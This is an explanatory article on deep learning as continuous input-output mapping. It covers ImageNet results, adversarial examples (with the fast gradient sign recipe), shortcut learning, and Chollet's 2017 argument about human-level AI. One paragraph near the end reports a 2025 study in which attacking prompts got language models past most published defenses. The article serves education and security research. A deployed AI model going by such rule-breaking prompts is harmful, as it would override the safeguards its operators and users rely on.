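# Deep learning as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and whether it leads to human-level AI

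## How a deep network maps inputs to outputs

Deep learning is a method of programming by example. To make a program that tells a handwritten 3 from an 8, an engineer sets up a mathematical function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of writing out the rules. A training procedure then changes the weights until the function's answers match a collection of examples. The function consists of simple layers, each feeding the next, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Such functions are known as deep networks, and most progress in artificial intelligence since about 2012 has come from them. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all rely on them.

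People have disagreed for about as long over whether this method can lead to AI with the abilities of a person. In May 2017, François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras programming library, published *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras Blog. He argued that the only real success of deep learning so far was to map one space to another by a continuous geometric transformation, given large amounts of human-annotated data, and that this was still a very long way from human-level AI. Most of the terms in that claim need little more than school arithmetic to explain.

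### Inputs and layers

A network operates on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025) starts with MNIST, a classic collection of grayscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. Reading the grid row by row and dividing each value by 255 turns the picture into a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Just as two numbers locate a point on graph paper and three locate a point in a room, these 784 numbers locate a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but distance in it follows the same formula.

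Text takes more work because letters, unlike pixels, are not already numbers. One option is to count how often each of 20,000 common words appears in a document, which turns the document into 20,000 counts but loses the word order. To keep the order, an engineer can turn a 280-character tweet into 280 short vectors, each with a 1 in the position assigned to that character and 0s everywhere else. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, split text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and give each token a vector whose entries are themselves weights in the network.

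The smallest part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and one more number, called the bias. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the sum is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called its activation function, to this sum. The most common activation function is relu(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves 0.87 unchanged. The older sigmoid function maps every number to a value between 0 and 1 and would return 0.70.

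A layer is a row of units that all receive the same input, x. It computes relu(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. Chollet's digit network has a layer of 512 units followed by a layer of 10, one for each digit, and a last step turns the ten results into probabilities. The network has 407,050 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. After training, it correctly identifies the first picture in the test set as a 7, with a probability of 0.99999.

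Without the nonlinear function, adding layers would be pointless. Two layers that only multiply and add give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), and that is again a single layer. A hundred such layers would reduce to one in the same way.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit can compute it. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it must output 0 for (0,0), so b is at most zero. It must output 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is at most zero, subtracting it from that sum leaves w₁ + w₂ + b, which is also positive. The unit therefore outputs 1 for (1,1), where the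 right answer is 0.

Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin use a network from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, with two units in the middle, or hidden, layer:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The four inputs are the corners of a square. The two corners whose answer is 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. The hidden layer maps both of them, (0,1) and (1,0), to the point (1,0), leaves (0,0) where it is, and moves (1,1) to (2,1). The straight line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½ then separates the merged point from the other two.

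On these four inputs exclusive-or is the same thing as parity, which is 1 when the sum of the inputs is odd and 0 when it is even. So try the network on 2 and 1. Their sum is 3, which is odd, and the answer should be 1. The hidden units give 3 and 2, and the output is 3 − 4 = −1. (Jurafsky and Martin apply relu to the output as well, so their version returns 0, which is also wrong.)

The network's output depends only on the sum of its inputs. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at 2, and continues down the same straight line, to −1 at 3 and −8 at 10. A third hidden unit, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with an output weight of 2, would correct the output at 3 but give 2 instead of 0 at 4. Each such unit adds one bend to the line, and parity needs a bend at every whole number, so no fixed network of this type can compute it for all whole numbers. If the inputs are a fixed number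 of zeros and ones, parity needs only a limited number of bends, and the course text *Breaking Through* points out that one hidden layer can compute it.

The form of the input also matters. If the network receives the last binary digit of each number instead of its size, so that 2 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, the same weights produce the right answer.

People chose this network's weights by hand rather than training it, so its error at 2 + 1 is no evidence about what training would produce. The error does show that a function can be right on every example anyone has checked and still be wrong on inputs just outside them.

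### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights and uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network's current answers are. When the answer is a single number, a common loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer.

The simplest way to lower the loss would be to test small changes to one weight at a time. *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example in which a weight of 0.3 produces a loss of 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.35 produces a loss of 0.6 and lowering it to 0.25 produces a loss of 0.4, so the weight should be lowered. But this takes two runs of the network for every weight, and there may be billions of weights. Gradient descent uses calculus instead. The backpropagation algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in one backward pass through the layers, and the training program then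 changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

The exclusive-or network described earlier can illustrate a step of gradient descent. Suppose an engineer adds the missing example, inputs 2 and 1 with answer 1, and adjusts only the two output weights, now 1 and −2. The output is −1, so the loss is (−1 − 1)² = 4. The slopes are 2 × (−2) × 3 = −12 for the first weight and 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8 for the second. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.12 and −1.92, the output rises to −0.48, and the loss falls to about 2.19. However, the output for inputs 1 and 1 changes from the correct value of 0 to 0.32. With this hidden layer, no pair of output weights fits all five examples, so gradient descent on all of them would settle on a compromise. In real training, the program also adjusts the hidden weights, and it repeats the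 step many thousands of times on small batches of examples.

The word "continuous" in Chollet's claim comes from this procedure. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and that slope exists only where a small change in the weight makes a small, predictable change in the loss. (ReLU has a corner at zero, where software picks a slope.) Functions built this way are also continuous in their inputs, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. As a picture changes, the probabilities for the ten digits shift smoothly, though the final choice of the most probable digit can change abruptly.

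### The paper ball, and the data behind it

Most points in the space of 784 dimensions are pictures of random static. Handwritten digits occupy a thin part of it, and slanting a 7 a little more or thickening its stroke gives another point in that part. Researchers say that such data lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

Chollet compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper. The ball is made of a red sheet and a blue sheet, each standing for one class of data, such as the 3s and the 8s, crumpled together so that no flat cut separates them. A person would undo the ball one small movement at a time. Each layer of a network corresponds to one such movement, and together the layers leave the sheets flat and apart. The comparison is loose in one respect, since a layer can also merge separate points, as the hidden layer did with (0,1) and (1,0),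 and hands cannot do that to paper.

A network that only memorized its examples would be of little use, so engineers hold some back to test it. MNIST has 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Chollet's network reaches 98.9% accuracy on the training set and 97.8% on the test set, so it makes errors about twice as often on new pictures. Researchers call this gap overfitting.

The test pictures are new only in a limited sense, because they come from the same collection as the training pictures. A network's training distribution is the range of examples it trained on and how often each kind occurred. A score on this sort of test set measures performance within that distribution, and the network can perform differently outside it. In a later chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard because its training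 data included leopards but no sofas.

In MNIST, a person has labelled every picture with the correct digit. Training on labelled data is called supervised training, and it relies on human work to produce the labels. Self-supervised training gets the correct answers from the data itself. For example, the network assigns probabilities to candidates for the hidden next word of a sentence, and the loss is computed using the actual word. Any page of text provides hundreds of such examples without human labelling, and large language models begin their training this way. The layers, the loss and gradient descent work the same way as in supervised training.

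### What one hidden layer can represent

A theorem from around 1990 often comes up in arguments about what networks can do. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved an early version for sigmoid-shaped activation functions. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, extended it to almost any activation function, relu among them. This universal approximation theorem runs as follows. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K of the input space, and any margin of error ε above zero. Then there is a network with one hidden layer,

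F(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

with some finite number N of hidden units, such that F(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in K. This holds if and only if the activation function σ is not a polynomial.

With relu and a single input, every hidden unit adds a bend to a line, and a line with enough bends can follow any curve. Polynomial activation functions fail because a sum of degree-5 polynomials, for example, never exceeds degree 5, however many units there are. The biases matter too. Leshno and colleagues point out that sums of sine functions without a bias are always odd functions, so they can never approximate a cosine. f must also be continuous, which a yes-or-no classification is not, but Cybenko showed that a network can still approximate such a classification everywhere except on a set of points with arbitrarily small total volume.

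The theorem guarantees only that an approximation exists. It puts no limit on N, the number of terms, and Cybenko suspected that the great majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The number of possible inputs grows quickly with dimension. Even with only ten brightness levels per pixel, there are 10⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST-sized pictures. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, deeper networks can often represent the same function with far fewer units, but learning the function is the hard part.

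The proof does not involve gradient descent. It shows that the right weights exist, but not whether training on a given set of examples will find them. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning, so Jurafsky and Martin go further than the theorem when they write that a network with one hidden layer "can be shown to learn any function".

The theorem also does not constrain F outside K. Two networks can agree to within ε on the whole unit square and differ by any amount at (2,1). Van Nuland proved a version for unbounded space in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, but it covers continuous functions that approach zero far from the origin, and parity does not approach zero.

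### Two meanings of human-level AI

Human-level AI, the other part of Chollet's claim, has no agreed definition. Many people now call much the same goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on a system's performance, regardless of how much data or computing went into it beforehand.

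In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knew and how much experience it needed, though he did not present this as the only valid definition. By this standard, a human-level system would have to learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do. A network that had learned from a million worked examples of every office job might meet OpenAI's definition but fall well short of Chollet's.

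Whether current systems count as AGI can therefore depend on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it under several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but not under those based on skill acquisition. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that the systems were replacing labor. Only one author did the scoring, and the systems have improved a good deal since, but the definitions have not converged. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration,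 he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this reply as a sign that the term had become marketing.

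## Success with labelled data and failures outside it, 2012 to 2017

The successes Chollet described in 2017 began in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won an annual contest in naming the object in a photograph. Computer vision researchers had been fairly sceptical of deep networks until then, as Yuille and Liu recall in *Deep Nets* (2018), but a few years later it could seem hard to publish anything that did not use one.

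### A million labelled photographs

The contest took its pictures from ImageNet, a collection that people had labelled by hand. It held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organizers gathered candidate pictures from search engines, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each one matched its category. Harder categories needed more votes. Confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five, far more than confirming that it showed a cat. When the organizers checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures themselves, they found five wrong labels.

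From 2012 on, contestants trained on 1,281,167 of these pictures, in 1,000 categories that included 120 breeds of dog. A program could give five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error was the share of test pictures for which all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | a method without deep learning | 28.2% |
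| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

All the winners from 2012 on are mappings of the kind described earlier. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the network turns it into 1,000 probabilities. The main difference from the digit network is the convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so the network can detect a pattern in one corner that it learned in another.

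Adding layers did not always help. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that introduced ResNet, an ordinary network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18, even on the training images. The larger network could represent everything the smaller one could, but gradient descent did not find weights that did as well. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so a block computes x + F(x) and needs to learn only the change F. With this addition and no extra weights, the 34-layer network made fewer errors than the 18-layer one. The entry that won the 2015 ImageNet competition combined six such networks, the deepest with 152 layers.

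The usual figure for human error on this test, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had this annotator practice on 500 pictures and then label 1,500, at about one a minute. A second annotator, who practiced on only 100, got 12.0% wrong, and nearly half of those errors happened because the annotator didn't think of the right category. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first network below 5.1%, with an error rate of 4.94%, some months before ResNet. It also said that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The network could tell a coucal from other birds, which most people cannot, but it missed 49% of the letter openers.

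Speech recognition and translation improved in the same period. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a system that got 5.8% of the words wrong in a standard set of telephone calls, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's older one on simple isolated sentences. These systems also map inputs to outputs. A speech network turns slices of sound, each a list of numbers, into probabilities for speech sounds or words. A translation network turns a sentence, plus the part of the translation already written, into probabilities for the next word. People had also supplied the right answers for these tasks, as transcripts and existing translations.

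Each of these networks performed one task. Yuille and Liu point out that a network trained to name the objects in ImageNet cannot locate the joints of a human body. Engineers could sometimes adapt a network to a related task, but they needed annotated data for that task too.

### Changes too small to see

An ImageNet score is an average over pictures drawn from the same source as the training pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked instead for the worst case close to a given picture. They treated the classifier as a function f from pixel values to labels. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, keeping every pixel within its permitted range. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered pictures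 adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, networks still classified about half of the digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial changes computed for one network also caused errors in others. Those computed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of digits in a network with hidden layers of 100 units, while somewhat larger random noise caused none.

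Szegedy and colleagues described the learned mappings as "fairly discontinuous". The mappings are technically continuous, but a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep, and these are steep enough that a change too small to see can greatly change the probabilities.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the steepness to many small changes adding up. If a unit sums n weighted inputs and each input can change by at most ε, the sum increases most when every input moves in the direction of its weight's sign. The total change is then εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.007, the sum changes by about 10.5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.03. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so over short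 distances it behaves much like one such unit.

This gave them a quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓJ the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes these slopes just as it does those for the weights. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and each pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and a photograph that the network had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the label became "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (Chollet used the same panda in his 2017 argument.)

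Adversarial images can mislead a classifier even without perfect control of the pixels it receives. OpenAI described images that still misled a classifier after someone printed them on ordinary paper and photographed them with a phone. In one case, the classifier labelled a washer as a safe. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding one fixed pattern to photographs changes the label a classifier gives to most of them.

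Defenses against adversarial examples helped less than their inventors hoped. Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data of an MNIST network, which cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when it misclassified one was still 81.4%. Defensive distillation appeared to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

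A model can have a high test score despite these failures, because the test covers only the training distribution and an attacker can choose inputs outside it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such models give sensible answers only near the thin manifold where the training data lie.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a different interpretation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture until a network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing gives 10%. The changes, though invisible to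 people, must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with the assigned classes in real photographs. On this account, the network has learned something true about the data, but it still does not rely on the same features as people do.

### Fitting random labels

A network might also do well on its training set by memorizing it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard networks could do this. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training picture with a random one, so that the labels had no relationship to the pictures, and trained as usual. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test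 set. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

They also proved that a relu network with only one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights.

The result undermined the standard explanation of why learning works. In classical theory, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern only if the family of functions is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data. These networks can, so their perfect training scores don't guarantee anything about their performance on new data, and the theory's limits on their test error are too loose to be useful.

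A network trained on correct labels does more than memorize them, since memorization alone would not let it classify 85.75% of new pictures correctly. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were therefore learning whatever pattern remained while memorizing the random labels. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), even training on purely random labels can speed up later training on other pictures, though in some setups it slows that training down.

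Researchers still disagree about why networks that fit real labels also do well on new pictures. A common answer is that gradient descent favors simple functions among the many that fit the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity in a single function with good performance on new data, although classical theory made such a connection for whole families of functions.

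### Texture, viewpoint and new photographs

Someone has to construct adversarial examples. Later tests used pictures that people could come across, or at least recognize easily, and revealed related weaknesses in the same kind of network.

The contest results gave an early hint that networks relied on texture. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy any entry had reached on each category and found that it averaged 94.6% for objects with a little surface texture and 90.5% for objects with none. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested this directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018), using pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% of those from a 50-layer ResNet.

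Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the training distribution but differs from the one people intended. In ordinary photographs elephant skin nearly always comes with an elephant, so a network that goes by skin has as low a loss as one that goes by shape. Gradient descent therefore doesn't favour the shape rule, and a test set from the same source doesn't show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The same design of network, trained on these pictures, went by shape 81% of the time, which showed that the shortcut had come largely from the data.

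Background and viewpoint can also affect whether a network recognises an object. Yuille and Liu recall that in one early dataset the fish were easy to find because only they had water behind them. They also report a test in which a network had to detect a sofa in a computer-generated room. Its average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, was 1.0 with the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal and 0.1 from the same side at 60 degrees. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a shorter 2019 version of their paper, adds a photograph of a monkey in the jungle with a guitar edited in. The network mistook the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird.

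Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new pictures by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. The networks that did best on the old test generally also did best on the new one, so years of tuning against the old test set probably did not cause the drop. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in workers' votes on the pictures had made the new test harder than intended, which may explain much of the drop. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

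*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately changed how objects appear in test photographs. People photographed household objects in their own homes, in assigned rooms, at unusual angles and in odd positions, such as a chair lying on its back. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, leading networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

### More varied data, and attacks in 2025 and 2026

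Larger and more varied training sets narrowed several of these gaps. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a network called CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them. They compared it with a 101-layer ResNet that had trained on ImageNet and had the same accuracy there:

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
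|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New test set by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The preference for texture also shrank. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a network that chose shape over texture 87% of the time, close to the human rate. These results count against the view that reliance on texture or familiar angles is built into deep networks. They are weaker evidence that the networks can handle unfamiliar images, because a web-sized training set contains many more sketches and odd angles.

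Researchers also found new shortcuts. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod with 99.7% confidence. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues showed five leading chatbot models altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count details such as the legs or stripes. The models averaged 17% correct and mostly gave the usual number. Newer models have since replaced all five.

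Deliberate attacks have been harder to deal with than changes of scene. Ten years after the panda, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported results for a network built to resist such attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, under standard attacks that can change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. They estimated that people would level off near 90% because some of the altered pictures really do look like something else, so the ceiling may be below 100%. Theorists are still working on why the weakness is so common, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that it is normal for convolutional networks.

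Language models, whose answers can change with the wording of a question, are also vulnerable to attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against prompts designed to make a model break its rules or follow an attacker's instructions. Their attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

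## The 2017 argument that such mappings fall short of human-level AI

Chollet did not regard failures such as the panda labelled "gibbon" as faults that better training would remove. In his May 2017 essay on the Keras Blog, he argued that they follow from the kind of function a deep network is. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Gradient descent needs slopes, so a network has to be a differentiable function, and therefore a continuous one.
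2. To learn such a function reliably, a network needs a dense sample of inputs paired with the right outputs.
3. Most computer programs are not functions of this kind. For most tasks, either no network of practical size does the job, or training cannot find the right weights, or the necessary data do not exist.
4. More layers and more data therefore relieve the problem only superficially.
5. People can adapt to situations far from anything they have experienced. Deep networks cannot, so they are still a long way from human-level AI.

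Chollet predicted from this that nobody could train a network simply to read a product description and produce the code, even with millions of descriptions, each paired with source code that engineers had written to match it. He wrote that programming, the scientific method, long-term planning and algorithm-like handling of data were out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw ...". Systems built around deep networks now do much of this, including programming, so either a step in his argument is wrong or these systems are no longer the plain mappings he described.

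### Local and extreme generalization

Chollet calls what networks do local generalization. They can handle new inputs very close to the training data, but their answers soon stop making sense further away. He credits people with extreme generalization, the ability to adapt to radically new situations with very little or no new data. He thinks people can do this because they have abstract models of the world and can apply them to things that never happened. For example, they can picture a horse wearing jeans or plan what they would do after winning the lottery.

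His main example is finding the launch settings that will land a rocket on the moon. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to cover the possible settings densely, whereas people worked out the physics and can use it to calculate settings that succeed within a few attempts. In another example, a network controls a human body and has to walk through a city without being hit by cars. People learn to do this without dying, but the network would learn only after many thousands of deaths, and it would have to relearn most of what it knew in a new city.

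Both of Chollet's examples are thought experiments in which the network starts with nothing, and both depend on how much of the humans' earlier learning one counts. The rocket engineers' equations rested on centuries of observation, and engineers lost many rockets while learning to build them. A child crossing the road has usually heard from a parent that cars are dangerous.

### Continuous functions that work as switches

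Continuity may seem to exclude discrete behaviour, such as a program's choice between two branches. In fact it excludes very little. Consider this function:

s(x) = relu(1000(x − ½) + ½) − relu(1000(x − ½) − ½)

The function is continuous, and a network with two hidden units can compute it. It equals 0 for every x below 0.4995 and 1 for every x above 0.5005, and it rises steeply between them. If the inputs are always close to 0 or 1, it works as a switch. Many systems also end with a discontinuous step, such as a classifier picking the most probable label.

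A network can compute logical operations just as easily. For inputs that are 0 or 1, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "and", since it equals 1 only when both inputs are 1, and 1 − x computes "not", since it swaps 0 and 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit from these two operations, so a large enough network can reproduce any such circuit exactly.

Chollet also wrote that even learning to sort was tremendously difficult for a network, but sorting numbers is a continuous mapping, since a small change in one number changes the sorted list only slightly. Of two numbers a and b, the larger is a + relu(b − a) and the smaller is b − relu(b − a). Nine such comparisons in a fixed order will sort any five numbers, so a fairly small network can sort five numbers perfectly.

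Steep functions do make training harder. The slope of s is zero except in a strip one-thousandth wide, so for nearly every example the gradient gives no information about which way to move the weights.

A better reason why most programs do not fit into a network is that one pass through a network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, while a program can loop for as long as its input requires. For example, a network that sorts five numbers cannot sort ten. But engineers can also run a network repeatedly. In his companion essay on the Keras Blog, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet noted that recurrent networks have slightly fewer limitations because they apply the same layers again and again. Theorists have since worked out in more detail what particular designs can compute.

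Chollet conceded part of this in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*. He wrote that one could to some extent embed discrete programs in a continuous function, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. He still described sorting as hard for a network to learn, though not impossible for it to represent. He called training a network to sort five numbers "an exercise in frustration". It takes a massive amount of data, the network still makes occasional mistakes, and it must be completely retrained to sort ten numbers.

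### What training finds

An experiment from 1997 shows the difference. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s, trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples (described in Marcus 2018, *Deep Learning*). The networks learned to copy these and some other even numbers, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they answered 14. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

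A network can easily represent copying, which is a very simple continuous function. The error comes from training. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, and every even number ends in 0. The slope for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to the last input digit never changed. The correct last output digit was also always 0, so "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there" fit the training examples equally well. People tend to choose the first rule, but nothing in these networks or their loss favoured it.

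How densely the examples must cover the inputs therefore depends on what the designer has built in. Convolutional layers, for example, remove the need to show a network a cat in every corner of a picture. Marcus accepted this but noted that such layers solve only one class of problem. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) cited a network with built-in assumptions about objects and their relations. It learned how physical systems move, and it also worked with numbers of objects it had not seen in training.

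This weakens the argument that scaling will fail because networks need dense sampling. If the problem is poor coverage, more varied data should help, as it did with CLIP. The claim that networks will fail at some tasks "no matter how much data" they are given would follow only if they could not represent the right programs at all, and the claim that they cannot is the weakest part of the argument. Chollet's other point, that training may not find the right program even when a network could represent it, is harder to dismiss, but it does not show in advance which tasks will stay out of reach.

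### How much people learn from little

Chollet's comparison also assumes that people learn by themselves and can adapt to situations far outside their experience. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, disputed both assumptions. People learn with supervision, though not with a label on every picture. Parents point at things and name them, and they teach broad categories such as "dog" before particular breeds. Adults look up a foreign word in a dictionary instead of waiting to hear it in enough contexts to learn its meaning.

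Hernandez-Garcia also gave examples of people failing outside their own training distribution. They are much worse at recognizing upside-down faces, although turning a picture over is a very simple change. A Spanish speaker can reuse a lot of knowledge when learning Italian but very little when learning Mandarin. With practice, people learn to recognize invented objects called Greebles from new angles, which suggests that this skill, too, depends on relevant experience. Evolution shaped the human brain over millions of years, so it doesn't start from random weights, and training a network from scratch may be more like evolution than like an adult learning something new.

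These points make the comparison fairer, but networks of the time still needed far more examples than infants, whatever explains the infants' advantage. In experiments by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds learned an abstract, language-like pattern from two minutes of unlabelled examples. Evolution may have prepared them to look for patterns, but they could not have been born knowing that particular one.

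### Other critics

Cognitive scientists made a similar case the year before Chollet. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguished recognizing patterns from building models that explain what caused them. Infants already know that objects are solid and continue to exist, and that other people have goals. They extend these models as they grow, combine parts of old concepts into new ones, and use what they learned on earlier tasks to learn new tasks faster, which Lake and colleagues called learning to learn.

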